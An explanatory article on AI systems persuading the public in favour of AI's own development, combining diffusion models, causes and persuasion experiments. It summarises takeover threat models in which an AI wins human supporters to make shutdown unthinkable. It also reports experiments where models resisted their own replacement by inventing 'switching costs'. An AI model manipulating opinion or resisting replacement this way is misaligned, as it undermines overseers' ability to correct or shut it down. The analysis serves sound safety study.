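# Self-propagating persuasion: could AI systems win public support for their own development, and would anyone notice?

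## What is self-propagating persuasion?

Self-propagating persuasion occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system influences people in favour of AI's own development or survival, which helps to produce more of the same influence. Some AI safety researchers worry about it because people now ask AI systems about AI, and the answers could sway decisions about how much AI to build and under what rules.

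Suppose a student asks a chatbot what to do after university. The chatbot lists machine-learning engineering first and describes AI as the field with the brightest future. The student is convinced, repeats this to friends and parents, and pays for a subscription. Some of the friends subscribe too, and one of them later votes for a candidate who promises public money for data centres. The revenue and goodwill help the company build its next model. The persuasion is self-propagating if that model gives the next student the same kind of answer.

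The first step in self-propagating persuasion is an ordinary one, in which a language model, the text-producing system behind a chatbot, gives answers that favor AI. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) found AI in 61.45% of the career lists they collected from eleven language models. It is much less certain whether the later steps happen, and no known study follows the whole process from one model's answers to the next model.

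Persuasion means changing what someone believes or does through communication, including by giving reasons that the person can inspect and reject. Manipulation is influence that works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgement. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, observes that the two are easy to conflate and reserves the word "persuasion" for giving reasons. A chatbot persuades if it sets out real wage figures for AI jobs, but manipulates if it invents the figures or plays on a lonely user's fear of losing its company. Self-propagating influence can take either form. Calling it "persuasion" does not imply wrongdoing, since El-Sayed and Brown (2024) point out that people willingly submit to persuasion when they want help with losing weight or learning a skill.

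### The five steps of the loop

The student's story breaks down into five steps, which together make up the loop:

1. **Model output.** A system produces answers, stories or expressions of attachment that present AI favourably.
2. **Changed beliefs.** Some of the people who read them come to think better of AI, or to trust it more.
3. **Onward spread.** Some of those people repeat the message to others.
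4. **Decisions about AI.** Customers, investors, voters and officials act on what they now believe: they buy, fund, permit or protect.
5. **Further systems.** The decisions help developers to build or keep in service systems that produce similar output.

An answer contributes to the loop only if it changes what happens next. If the student was already going to study machine learning, the chatbot's praise made no difference. Even when an answer changes someone's beliefs, it often doesn't change their decisions. A voter may think well of AI and still choose a candidate because of the candidate's housing policy.

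Onward spread is the only step the loop does not need. A person who has talked to a chatbot can buy a subscription or write to a legislator without telling anyone else. Burtell and Woodside (2023) similarly argue in *Artificial Influence* that a system in conversation with millions of people could shift opinion directly, whereas older movements had to persuade some people who then persuaded others.

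The last step is not guaranteed. Praise for AI in general may send money to a rival of the company whose chatbot gave the answer, but the loop continues if the rival's model answers in much the same way. If the developers of the next model notice the slant and train it out, the loop stops, however much money the earlier enthusiasm raised.

### How far an idea travels

Onward spread has a well-developed mathematics, which students of ideas borrowed from epidemiology. Its central quantity is the reproduction number, R: for an idea, the average number of new spreaders that each existing spreader creates. A simple version multiplies three things:

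R = n × p × q

Here n is the number of people a spreader reaches, p is the share of them the spreader persuades, and q is the share of the persuaded who pass the message on. When R is above 1, each round of spreading is larger than the last, until few new people are left to reach. When R is below 1, each round is smaller and the spread dies out.

Suppose each spreader tells 20 people that AI deserves more public money, 5% of them are persuaded, and 30% of those persuaded repeat the claim. Each spreader then creates an average of R = 20 × 0.05 × 0.3 = 0.3 new spreaders. If 1,000 people start, they create 300 new spreaders, who create 90, who create 27, and so on. The total is the starting number divided by (1 − R), or 1,000 ÷ 0.7, which is about 1,429 spreaders including the first 1,000. Each persuades one person on average (20 × 0.05), so word of mouth persuades about 1,429 people, of whom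 about 429 spread the claim.

Real campaigns look more like this than like an epidemic. Iribarren and Moro (2007), in *Information diffusion epidemics in social networks*, tracked an email campaign in eleven European markets, in which people recommended a company newsletter to friends. Only 8.79% of those who received a recommendation passed one on, to an average of 2.96 people each, so R was about 0.26. The 8.79% stands in for both p and q, because the researchers counted who passed the message on, not who believed it. The campaign still reached 31,183 people, 77% of them by word of mouth. A related formula predicted an average chain of 4.39 people, close to the measured average of 4.34.

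The fit is impressive, but the campaign is a weak guide to how readily people repeat an opinion, because senders could win a laptop and forwarding a newsletter offer takes no conviction. Two other findings apply better to opinions. First, most of the transmission came from a few people who sent unusually many recommendations, which the averages hid. Second, in markets where a larger share of people passed the message on, each sender also wrote to more friends, so added appeal increased the spread in both ways.

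The same compounding would matter for arguments about AI. In the invented example, if only p changed, it would have to rise from 5% to almost 17% for R to reach 1. If a better argument raised p and q in equal proportion, R would reach 1 when about 9% of listeners were persuaded and about 55% of those repeated the argument.

The formula also assumes that the message stays the same, which it may not. *Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) studied ideas that lead whoever adopts them to pass them on, and is the closest published research to self-propagating persuasion. The adopters were AI agents (language models that can act on their own, for example by writing files and sending messages), so the results do not transfer directly to people. In one set-up, agents met in pairs, exchanged messages and then lost all memory except for their files. An idea would tend to spread exponentially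 if each agent met more than 1/p others, where p is now the chance that one meeting passes the idea on.

Some of the ideas spread widely but lost their original meaning. A message about American dominance had become, some meetings later, a remark about the computing infrastructure that the agents ran on. An argument for AI could change in the same way as people repeat it, and by the time a slogan has spread widely, it might no longer support any particular position. Papadopoulos and colleagues call the risk among agents "real but currently limited".

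Persuasion with a low R can still reach many people if its source never stops. Mpox spread this way in the 1980s, when it was called monkeypox. Its reproduction number among people was about 0.3, according to an estimate cited in *Controlling emerging zoonoses at the animal-human interface* (Mummah, Hoff and colleagues, 2020). No human outbreak could sustain itself, but cases kept appearing because animals kept infecting people. With a steady supply of introductions, the total number of cases in a period is the number of introductions divided by (1 − R), and the share of cases that people catch from other people equals R.

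A widely used chatbot could play the same role as the animals. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that its answers turn 1,000 users a month into spreaders of a claim and that R is 0.3. The claim then gains about 1,429 spreaders a month while the chatbot stays in use, and 70% of them come directly from the chatbot. If the model is withdrawn or its answers change, the last 1,000 users it turned into spreaders lead to 300 new spreaders in the next round, then 90, then 27.

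The parallel also helps show where to intervene. Halving the number of people the chatbot converts would halve the total, to about 714 a month, while halving the spread from person to person would reduce it only to about 1,176. Mummah and colleagues' formula implies that halving the spread is more effective only when R is above two-thirds. At low values of R, the model's output affects the total far more than what people do with it afterwards.

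### How it differs from advertising, propaganda and lobbying

Marketers knew the value of a large starting audience long before chatbots. In *Viral Marketing for the Real World*, Watts, Peretti and Frumin (2007) advised big companies to combine paid advertising with easy sharing rather than hope for a message that "goes viral", since even a little sharing adds people to a large starting audience. A campaign for the detergent Tide Coldwater had an R of only 0.041, but it began with 960,954 people and gained 40,679 more. An appeal for hurricane relief, with an R of 0.769, grew from 7,064 people to 30,608.

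A chatbot that speaks well of AI to a vast audience looks like such a campaign from the outside. It closely resembles other organised persuasion in some respects but not in others.

| | Who benefits? | Who chose the goal? | Do recipients pass it on? | Does success produce more persuaders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary persuasion** | The speaker, the listener or both | The speaker | Sometimes | Only if listeners take up the cause |
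| **Advertising** | The advertiser, and buyers if the product is good | The advertiser | Sometimes, seldom enough to sustain the spread | Indirectly: sales can pay for more advertisements |
| **State propaganda** | The government or ruling group | Officials | Often, and governments encourage it | Yes, while power lasts and pays for more |
| **Industry lobbying** | The firms that pay for it | The firms and their lobbyists | Little need: the targets can act themselves | Indirectly: a favourable law can raise the profits that fund lobbying |
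| **Self-propagating persuasion by AI** | AI developers and investors, perhaps users | A company, a user, or nobody | Sometimes, though the loop can work without it | Yes: support helps to produce systems that give similar answers |

Influence that reinforces itself is not new. Burtell and Woodside describe ideas that strengthen the position of the people who spread them, such as the belief that kings held their power from God, which helped free kings from the control of parliaments and popes. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) treats ideologies as memes, units of culture that copy themselves from mind to mind, and cites Nazism as one that drove its adherents to spread it through propaganda and war. *Persuasion Tools*, a Center on Long-Term Risk essay labelled as speculation, suggests that AI could speed up this process, because larger ideologies have more money and data to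 build better persuasion tools, and the tools improve with use.

In all these cases, though, the persuader is separate from the thing promoted. A detergent company, for example, has to decide whether to spend its profits on another advertising campaign. With AI, the product is itself the persuader, so every sale leads to more conversations in which it can persuade people, and nobody has to commission another campaign.

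The other real difference is where the goal comes from. *The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (2024) defines propaganda as communication meant to sway an audience, often with misleading information that fits a narrative. Propaganda, advertisements and lobbying all come from somebody who wants the audience swayed, so journalists and courts can look for the client, the budget and the instructions. A company could train its chatbot to promote AI, which would be both advertising and self-propagating persuasion, but self-propagating persuasion could also happen without a client.

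### Influence without a plan or a lie

Many definitions of persuasion require that the speaker intend to change the listener's mind. These definitions fit machines badly because, as the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) notes, notions like intention and belief do not apply straightforwardly to language models. Burtell and Woodside therefore drop the requirement and define AI persuasion as any process by which AI systems alter their users' beliefs. In *Emergent Persuasion*, Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025) have since investigated whether models persuade without being prompted to.

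Nobody planned the best-known early case. In 2022 Google asked one of its engineers, Blake Lemoine, to check whether its conversational model LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, and went public with the claim after his supervisor dismissed it and put him on leave. The case follows the loop from model output to a changed belief to the spread of that belief, but it does not show that anyone made a different decision about AI as a result.

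Self-propagating persuasion can consist entirely of true statements, just as it can happen without intention. A chatbot that tells the student that AI jobs pay better may be right. When Trabelsi and colleagues matched AI jobs with other jobs of the same occupation, industry, state and wage level in United States government records, the AI jobs paid 2.66% more. The language models exaggerated a real advantage. A true statement can still change beliefs, spread from friend to friend and help to fund the next model. A fact-checker would find nothing to correct in a conversation made up of such statements, even if the chatbot had slanted it by mentioning some facts and leaving out others.

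Self-propagation describes how an influence works, not whether it is bad. The concept is broad enough to include a good engineering textbook, which helps to produce engineers, some of whom write textbooks. If AI deserves public support, a loop that spreads that view does some good. But the loop strengthens whatever message wins support, whether or not it is accurate. Burtell and Woodside warn that effective machine persuasion could further disconnect a belief's chance of spreading from its truth, since a system can quickly produce an elaborate story to explain away any inconsistency. Whether the loop does harm therefore depends on how well people can check what they hear, and on whether the case against AI reaches them as easily as the case for it.

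### How a model can acquire a bias that nobody chose

A large language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights. During pre-training, the first stage of training, the developer runs an enormous amount of text through the model. The model predicts the next fragment of a word, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual text, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct continuation more likely. After many repetitions, the model can continue almost any text in the way its training material would suggest.

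The second stage, post-training, turns the model into a usable assistant. Developers train it on examples of good answers. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people or other models compare answers and mark the better one, and the program adjusts the weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely. Companies usually also give the model written instructions before each conversation.

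Engineers don't have to write a rule for what a model says about AI. As Burtell and Woodside observe, developers have complete control over a model's weights in theory, but they don't program them by hand, and nobody knows how to put a property such as honesty into them directly. What the model has absorbed shows up only in its answers. When someone asked GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, what cold weather tells us about global warming, it replied that global warming is a hoax. It probably picked this up from the human writing in its training data, where that misconception is common.

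Feedback can correct such errors. On TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions, GPT-4's score rose from about 29% to about 59% after training with human feedback. But the method depends on what raters notice. A false statement about the climate stands out, but a list of five careers with AI at the top looks like sensible advice, and a rater who sees one list at a time can't tell that AI tops most of the others too. A slight preference for AI can therefore pass through every stage of training and reach every user of the model, even if nobody wanted it.

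Such a preference could come from enthusiastic training text, the tastes of raters, a company's commercial interest or aims that the model acquires in training. A user cannot tell from the wording of the career advice alone which of these produced it.

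## Why would an AI system promote its own development?

At least six different processes could lead a model to speak in favour of AI, and only one of them requires the model to have aims of its own. The remedy depends on which process is responsible. A developer can rebalance training text that is too enthusiastic about AI, but that won't stop a company from instructing its chatbot to praise AI. A model with a goal of its own might respond to retraining by promoting AI less openly.

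### Public support as a means to other goals

The oldest explanation concerns goal-directed systems, which choose actions by how well they serve an objective. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) argued that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will have several "drives", including one to improve themselves, unless their designers counteract them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) developed this idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Suppose a system's only goal is to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It needs hardware and electricity, and it can't calculate if someone switches it off. Getting those resources and staying in operation are both easier if the public likes AI, so the system has a reason to make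 AI popular even though its goal has nothing to do with AI.

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that something can be useful to have without being worth pursuing. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because the attempt takes too much time and will probably fail. An AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, since that would delay the milk. To examine the thesis more carefully, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Such an agent is more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, keep its desires as they are, or leave more options open later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement.

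Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds more truth in the thesis. He defines power as the range of outcomes, or of gambles over outcomes, that an agent can bring about, and proves that an agent with random goals is at least as likely to choose more power as less. But some options cannot be ranked by power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. Option A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. Option B lets it pick one outcome to have a probability of 1/2, while each of the others has 1/6. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better with A, which guarantees a good result, than with B, which gives it a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that values only one outcome does better with B, which makes that outcome 1/2 likely instead of 1/3.

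Without some knowledge of a system's goals, we also can't tell from instrumental convergence whether it would seek public enthusiasm or try to avoid attention. A system that only needs to avoid a ban might gain most from being dull and unnoticed, whereas one that needs ten new data centres would gain from enthusiasm.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, adds that the usual argument for catastrophe needs agents that pursue power to an extreme degree. An agent can want power without going that far, just as most people want money but hardly any rob banks for it. This objection is weaker against self-propagating persuasion, which doesn't require extreme behavior. A system would sacrifice very little by including a kind word about AI in a list of careers, so perhaps any system with a use for goodwill would do so. Gallow's answer to arguments of this type is that what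 counts as a sacrifice depends on what the agent wants. A system that values accurate advice sacrifices something it values whenever it slants an answer.

Existing models may not have such goals, and Tarsney says he has given no reason to think real systems' goals resemble random ones. Thorstad doubts that modern language models would adopt extreme goals, because they have absorbed so much human moral understanding. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence told to cure cancer as fast as possible, and whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. It said it would not. This is weak evidence, because what a model says it would do may differ from what it does. Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues (2026) warn in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* that training can teach models to deny any wish to survive while they still act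 to preserve themselves.

### Winning people over before taking control

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model* (2025), an essay whose author calls the whole idea very uncertain, describes a hypothetical goal-directed system that is good at persuasion but too weak to take control by force. It runs in one large data centre, can't copy itself elsewhere without losing much of its ability, and has permission to talk to the public. If it started building a drone factory or a biology laboratory, people would notice and shut it down. So it first tries to gather enough human supporters to make a shutdown unthinkable, and leaves its real goals for later.

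The essay predicts that this will look like an ordinary political or religious movement, with both believers and opportunists. The same material carries three messages. Devoted followers see an almost divine figure in it. More sceptical readers take the religion as a metaphor for a prosperous partnership between people and AI. The most sophisticated conclude that the AI will win anyway and that they had better join. Each group has a reason not to correct the simpler believers. The company that owns the system tolerates this because engaged users help pay for its enormous investment.

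This scenario requires that, for a long time, AI systems can sway opinion but can't safely seize infrastructure, and that one system is well ahead of the others. If many groups had comparable systems, at least one would probably try a faster route than persuasion. The author scored the world of late 2025 at only 2 out of 10 for having a single dominant system, and at 3 out of 10 both for AI's ability to plan such a campaign and for its ability to influence people, but called the scores highly subjective.

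One objection to the plan is that a mass campaign could be as dangerous for the system as a grab for power. The author replies that people watch for overt threats and miss gradual shifts in belief, so the system will always have some small, safe next step. But small steps add up, and a campaign run through a chatbot leaves a written record of each one. The scenario also fits poorly with Tarsney's analysis. He finds instrumental convergence most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power. A system that has to win public support doesn't yet have that chance, so the scenario works only if the system is patiently planning for a time when it will.

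Another online essay, *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do*, argues that such a system would need to be only slightly more persuasive than humans. Lenin and Hitler gained control of nations with human abilities, so an AI could back several promising people and concentrate on those who made progress. The AI could also start with the head of an AI company. According to the essay, such people would probably be easy targets, because those who expect AI to turn out well are more likely to end up in these jobs.

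The essay began as an argument with a friend, who thought power works something like an efficient market, in which rivals adapt to any new tactic. A commenter added that evolution has strongly selected for skill at persuasion, unlike skill at mathematics, so machines may take longer to surpass humans at persuasion. The historical examples don't settle the matter either, because they include only people who succeeded, and the essay acknowledges that most people with such ambitions fail. An AI that backed many failed attempts before one succeeded would give the public many chances to notice.

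Another commenter asked what an AI would do with its influence if it still needed humans to run civilisation. Someone answered that it would convince everyone that AI was safe, speed up the deployment of robots that could do the work, and then take over. In that scenario, self-propagating persuasion would be a deliberate strategy.

*Partial value takeover without world takeover* (Grace, 2024) suggests that an AI system with unusual values could spread them without taking over the world. It could write essays, coin slang or, if it talks to billions of people, take its values for granted in everyday answers. Grace guesses that, for most systems that can't take over the world, this is a better bet than hiding their values until they can, and that controlling 1% of the world might be worth something like 1% of the future. Grace offers this as a passing thought. If this is right, people would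 have a better chance of noticing such a system than one that hides its values, but human values could also change a good deal before anyone had reason to fear a takeover.

### Training on approval

A model can learn to make people fond of it without having any goal. Developers who train on human feedback usually limit how far the model can drift from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised version of this method, training multiplies the model's odds of giving one answer over another by the raters' odds of preferring it, raised to some power. This power is higher when the developers allow more drift.

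As an invented example, suppose raters prefer a warm answer about "our journey together" to a plain one in 55% of comparisons. If the model gave both equally often before training, and training raises the raters' odds to the power of 10, the new odds are (55/45)¹⁰, or about 7.4 to 1, and the model gives the warm answer 88% of the time. A preference too slight for any single rater to mention can thus become the model's usual manner. Users who grow attached to that manner are likely to defend the product and pay for the next one.

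Rewarding an AI system for approval can also make it less likely to promote AI. A user who dislikes AI may prefer to hear it criticised, and developers can tell raters to mark down any claim to have feelings. *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (Kulveit, 2025) notes that companies want their assistants to appear harmless and often instruct them to deny being conscious. The cocoon essay raises the concern that companies will tolerate dubious behaviour that keeps users engaged, but acknowledges that OpenAI took steps to limit users' exposure to GPT-4o, to which some people had become strongly attached.

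Approval training rewards a model for pleasing people, so it encourages praise of AI only when people like hearing it. Someone who already enjoys talking to a chatbot would hear more of this praise than someone who distrusts it, so the process is better at deepening support than at winning over opponents.

### Which systems survive

Users and companies also choose among finished systems, and their choices can favour traits that nobody set out to create. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Dan Hendrycks argued that AI systems meet the conditions for evolution by natural selection because they vary, later ones inherit features from earlier ones, and some spread more than others. A trait can spread quickly this way. If the ratio of models with the trait to models without it grows by 50% each generation, a trait that starts in 10% of the models in use will be in about 46% of them after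 five generations.

Which traits spread depends on who selects them. Where nobody moderates, Kulveit expects selection to favour AI personas that claim to be conscious, form bonds with users or arouse their protective instincts, as the "spiral" personas do. Commercial developers instead select for assistants that seem harmless and content to serve. Kulveit thinks this leads to a softer message about partnership or AI's moral standing, and that the overall effect remains unclear.

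Natural selection in biology may be a poor guide, though, because companies release few generations of models, train many of them largely afresh, and compete mostly on ability and price. A likeable manner could still spread alongside ability, because developers reuse data and methods from their successful models. But a model that praises AI in general gains no advantage over its rivals, because they benefit equally from the praise. Competition between models should therefore produce attachment to particular products. It would produce enthusiasm for the whole field only if AI as a whole were competing against something else, such as human workers or a proposed ban.

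### Optimism in the training text

Models may also praise AI because people do, just as GPT-3 probably picked up its denial of global warming from human writing. Companies publish announcements about their AI products, careers writers recommend AI jobs, and some of the most quotable writing about AI is openly celebratory, such as Marc Andreessen's "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto". A model that predicts the next words of a careers article will tend to put AI near the top of its recommendations, even if it was never trained on human approval.

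But the same training text includes stories about robot uprisings and long essays on how AI might kill everyone, so a model's answers probably aren't optimistic on every topic. They depend on which kind of text the question resembles. A question about jobs resembles a careers page, while a question about the fate of humanity resembles an essay on AI risk or the plot of a film. If training text is the main cause, the bias should be strong in career and investment advice, and weak or reversed in philosophy and fiction.

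This explanation also makes the evidence for the others harder to interpret. Many stories about AI include machines that resist being switched off. A model told that it will be replaced may argue for its survival because it is imitating those stories, and its words would look the same as those of a system with a real goal of surviving.

### Someone steers the model

A developer could train a model to favour AI, and an operator (a business that builds its own service on someone else's model) could instruct it to do so. In a 2020 Center on Long-Term Risk essay on persuasion tools, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined chatbots with millions of daily users. Their owners would first optimise them to hold people's attention and could then retrain them to persuade people that certain governments are good or certain ideologies are true.

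His argument rests on data and quick feedback. Earlier propagandists had only slow, unreliable signs of success, whereas a system with access to millions of conversations could learn what works on each type of person. In one of his invented examples, a system challenges people to justify a prejudice against machine consciousness, expresses sympathy when they become flustered, and changes the subject. When it argues for machine rights a week later, half of them agree, compared with 10% otherwise.

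Kokotajlo expected persuasion tools to improve gradually, along with defences against them, and put only a 5% chance on the tools mattering more than the problem of aligning AI with human values. He thought it unlikely that truth would win more easily if every side had equally good tools, partly because two decades of internet use had not had that effect, though he took the hope seriously. Even small gains worried him, because he thought a tool that made someone's requests 30% more likely to succeed would be a big deal.

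Deliberate steering is hard to keep secret, which is a reason to doubt that companies would do it. Employees leak information, researchers compare products, and a company caught rigging its chatbot would lose customers. But a company may have little to hide, because an instruction to "be positive about technology" looks like a matter of tone. An executive who sincerely believes that AI will cure diseases may see nothing wrong with it. If *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* is right that such executives are easily charmed by their own models, a model's flattery could even lead one of them to give the instruction.

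### Comforting ideas about being replaced

Alternatively, people may develop and spread the ideas themselves, with AI systems contributing very little. Kulveit applies this account to successionism, the view that AI will replace humanity and that this is desirable, heroic or at least inevitable. He considers the view false and dangerous, but he asks why it might spread rather than whether it is true.

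He argues that AI creates uncomfortable conflicts in people's minds. Many who build it know the arguments that it could be catastrophic, but want to see themselves as good. Others grieve at the thought that their skills will become obsolete, or fear being on the wrong side of history. People constantly recombine old ideas and repeat the combinations that ease this discomfort. Over time, this works like a search that favours stories in which AI developers are heroes, history is on their side and the future will be good.

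People have already come up with arguments that an AI system could use to promote AI development. Some writers dwell on human cruelty and irrationality, which makes the loss of humanity seem less sad. Others extend the case against racism and speciesism to digital minds. The roboticist Hans Moravec called future machines our "mind children", and other authors have presented the only choice as whether to hasten automation or wait for someone else to do so. Kulveit regards full successionism as one of the less common ways to ease the discomfort. Other ways, which also encourage building more AI, include believing that the risk is low or that "it's better if the good guys develop AGI" (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work).

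One commenter objected that almost the same essay could describe concern about AI safety as a self-spreading set of ideas, and that Kulveit had psychoanalysed his opponents before answering their arguments. Kulveit replied that he had similar concerns about the spread of "doom" ideas, and that readers struggle to see the point of an abstract account without a case study. He conceded that several examples would have been better than one.

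The objection has force, because people can believe something for comfort and still be right, and pessimists can have psychological motives too. A survey could check one claim in Kulveit's account, that the discomfort, and so the appeal of these ideas, should be greatest among people close to AI development. He illustrates the ideas with quotations but doesn't count how many people hold them. Chatbots also fit into his account, because they can now repeat such ideas to people who would never have read Moravec.

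### What each cause predicts

Migliarini and colleagues' experiment on software upgrades is the best available illustration of how to separate these causes. They gave language models the benchmark scores of an AI system in use and a slightly better replacement, and asked whether to switch. Each model answered twice, once in the role of the system in use and once in the role of the replacement. The scores stayed the same, so a model that judged only by the scores would give the same answer both times. The self-preservation rate is the share of the 1,000 scenarios in which a model opposed the switch as the system in use but supported it as the replacement.

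Of 23 models, 13 had a rate above 40%. Rates ranged from 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 77.7% for a version of Grok 4 Fast. A model that answered at random would favor itself in both roles 25% of the time, but it would also vote against its own interest in both roles just as often, a pattern Migliarini and colleagues found extremely rare. The rate was highest when the replacement was only slightly better, which left room for models to invent "switching costs".

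The results depended on how the experiment was set up. In one version of the Qwen3-30B model, the rate rose by 4.8 percentage points when the prompt announced that a competitor would answer too, and fell by 8.7 points when it described the replacement as a fine-tuned version of the same model. With real product names and published scores, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted replacement by its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, in 89% of trials but by Claude Sonnet 4.5 in only 27%, although both had better scores than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The experiment can't show whether this preference comes from training text about product families or from deliberate tuning. Nor does it establish a motive, because a goal-directed system would defend its position, and so would a model that imitates the many people who have argued for keeping their jobs. These decisions about upgrades may also be a poor guide to how a model talks to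 the public about AI.

The same three variables, the stakes for the model, the named beneficiary and the maker's interests, can help to distinguish the six causes.

| Cause | Does the bias grow when the model's own fate is at stake? | Whom does it favour? | Does it follow the maker's interests? | What else would we expect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Goal-directed system** | Yes | Itself, and successors that share its goals | Only where they serve its own goals | Less bias when it expects scrutiny |
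| **Approval training** | No: it depends on the user's feelings | The assistant in the conversation, or whatever the user already likes | Indirectly, since attached users pay | Little bias before post-training, and more with users who like AI |
| **Selection among systems** | No | The product people keep, more than AI in general | Partly, since profitable products survive | Growth over several generations of models |
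| **Training text** | Only if the prompt resembles stories of threatened machines | AI in general, and companies with good press | No: models from different makers lean the same way | Bias straight after pre-training, which varies by topic |
| **Deliberate steering** | Only if the instructions call for it | Whoever gives the instructions | Yes, if the maker gives them | A change when the instructions or the owner change |
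| **Human culture** | No | AI in general and the people who build it | No | The same ideas in human writing, especially near the AI industry |

Several of these explanations overlap. If either training text or human culture were the cause, we would expect every maker's models to praise AI in general. The two are hard to separate because people in that culture wrote the text, but cultural ideas should also be common among people who seldom use chatbots. Approval training and selection both favour an assistant that people grow fond of. Approval training can produce this trait within a single model, whereas selection needs several generations.

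A bias that grows with the stakes is the most distinctive sign of a goal-directed system, but imitation of fiction can produce it too. A tester could distinguish the two by describing the same threat in dry technical language that resembles no story. The bias should fade if the model was only imitating fiction and persist if it has a goal. A capable system might still recognise the test and hide its bias, so a low bias score is harder to interpret than a high one.

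Favouritism towards the maker is the most ambiguous result in the table. It could come from an instruction, flattering coverage in the training text, raters who liked the brand, or the system treating its maker's next model as a continuation of itself. If the favouritism disappears when a tester removes the company's written instructions, those instructions were the cause. If it remains, the developer can check whether the model already had it before post-training, which would point to the training text. Outsiders with access only to the finished chatbot can't run either test.

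## How well do AI systems persuade in experiments?

The loop only works if a model's answers change what people think, whatever makes the model speak well of AI. Many experiments have found that a conversation with an AI system can change people's opinions on subjects such as immigration, pensions and the monarchy. In the most recent experiments, AI did better than champion debaters. Researchers have hardly begun to test whether AI systems can also change opinions about AI.

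### How researchers measure persuasion

Most of these experiments follow the same design. Participants, who usually come from a website that pays people to take part in research, rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns each person to one of two groups. The first group has a typed conversation with a person or a model that argues for the statement. The second, the control group, talks about something unrelated. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again.

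The control group matters because people's ratings can change even when nobody tries to persuade them, for instance if they think harder the second time. Suppose both groups start at an average of 50, and the group that had the conversation ends at 63 while the control group ends at 51. The effect of the conversation is the difference between the final averages, 12 points. These are points on the rating scale, so the result doesn't mean that 12% of people changed sides. The conversation might have moved everyone by 12 points, or a fifth of them by 60 and the rest not at all.

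Experimental designs vary. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), for example, the control group watched an unrelated video, and each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. People who start out opposed have more room to move, so a 10-point effect in one experiment isn't necessarily more impressive than an 8-point effect in another.

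### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the most demanding test of AI against human persuaders, with four experiments, 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. The researchers registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results later. In the first three experiments, participants discussed one of ten British policy questions for about 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders were six models from four companies, all instructed to persuade by giving information.

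The researchers sought out strong human opponents. They held a tournament for 1,154 ordinary participants and invited back roughly the top tenth. They also recruited 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues and had three weeks' notice. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and a typical one had held about 10,000 such conversations at work. Most of these groups competed for a top prize of £1,000.

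| Human persuaders | Preparation | Effect on opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **132 ordinary participants** | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| **87 tournament winners** | About 3 hours of practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| **19 professional canvassers** | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| **56 elite debaters** | About 8 hours of paid research and some practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
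| **43 of the same debaters, after coaching** | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

AI moved opinion by about 13 points, so its lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over people with no training. The researchers also estimated each human's effect separately in the first two experiments, and nobody did better than the AI average. The best individual, a debater after coaching, reached 9.9 points.

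During the coaching, the debaters could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their earlier conversations had shifted the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. When they tried again, their messages were 19% longer and their conversations contained 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance.

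Limiting the AI's speed and reply length did close the gap. In the first experiment, debaters wrote 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. Hackenburg and colleagues then limited the AI to about 51 words and 92 seconds. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Word for word, the AI was no more persuasive than a well-prepared champion, but without these limits it could say far more in the same conversation.

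The rules of the experiment may have widened the gap a little. Nobody could copy and paste, and the humans couldn't start typing until the other person had replied, whereas a real campaigner can send prepared answers. But the unconstrained AI is the realistic one, because commercial chatbots write long answers quickly, without a 92-second delay.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour. Participants talked for about ten minutes with Claude Opus 4.6 or with one of 18 canvassers from the firm, which had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. In the June version of the paper, the AI increased the average gift by 17.2 pence compared with the control group, and the canvassers by 6.4 pence. A revised version reports an increase of 14.7 pence for the AI.

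The sums are tiny, and participants gave away money that they had only just received. This is very different from making a monthly payment, let alone investing in an AI company. The paper's summary gives only an imprecise ratio when it describes AI as nearly three times as effective as the canvassers, because the margin of error for the canvassers' effect runs from zero to 12.8 pence. The canvassers also had to type, whereas charity canvassers usually work face to face.

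### How AI overtook people

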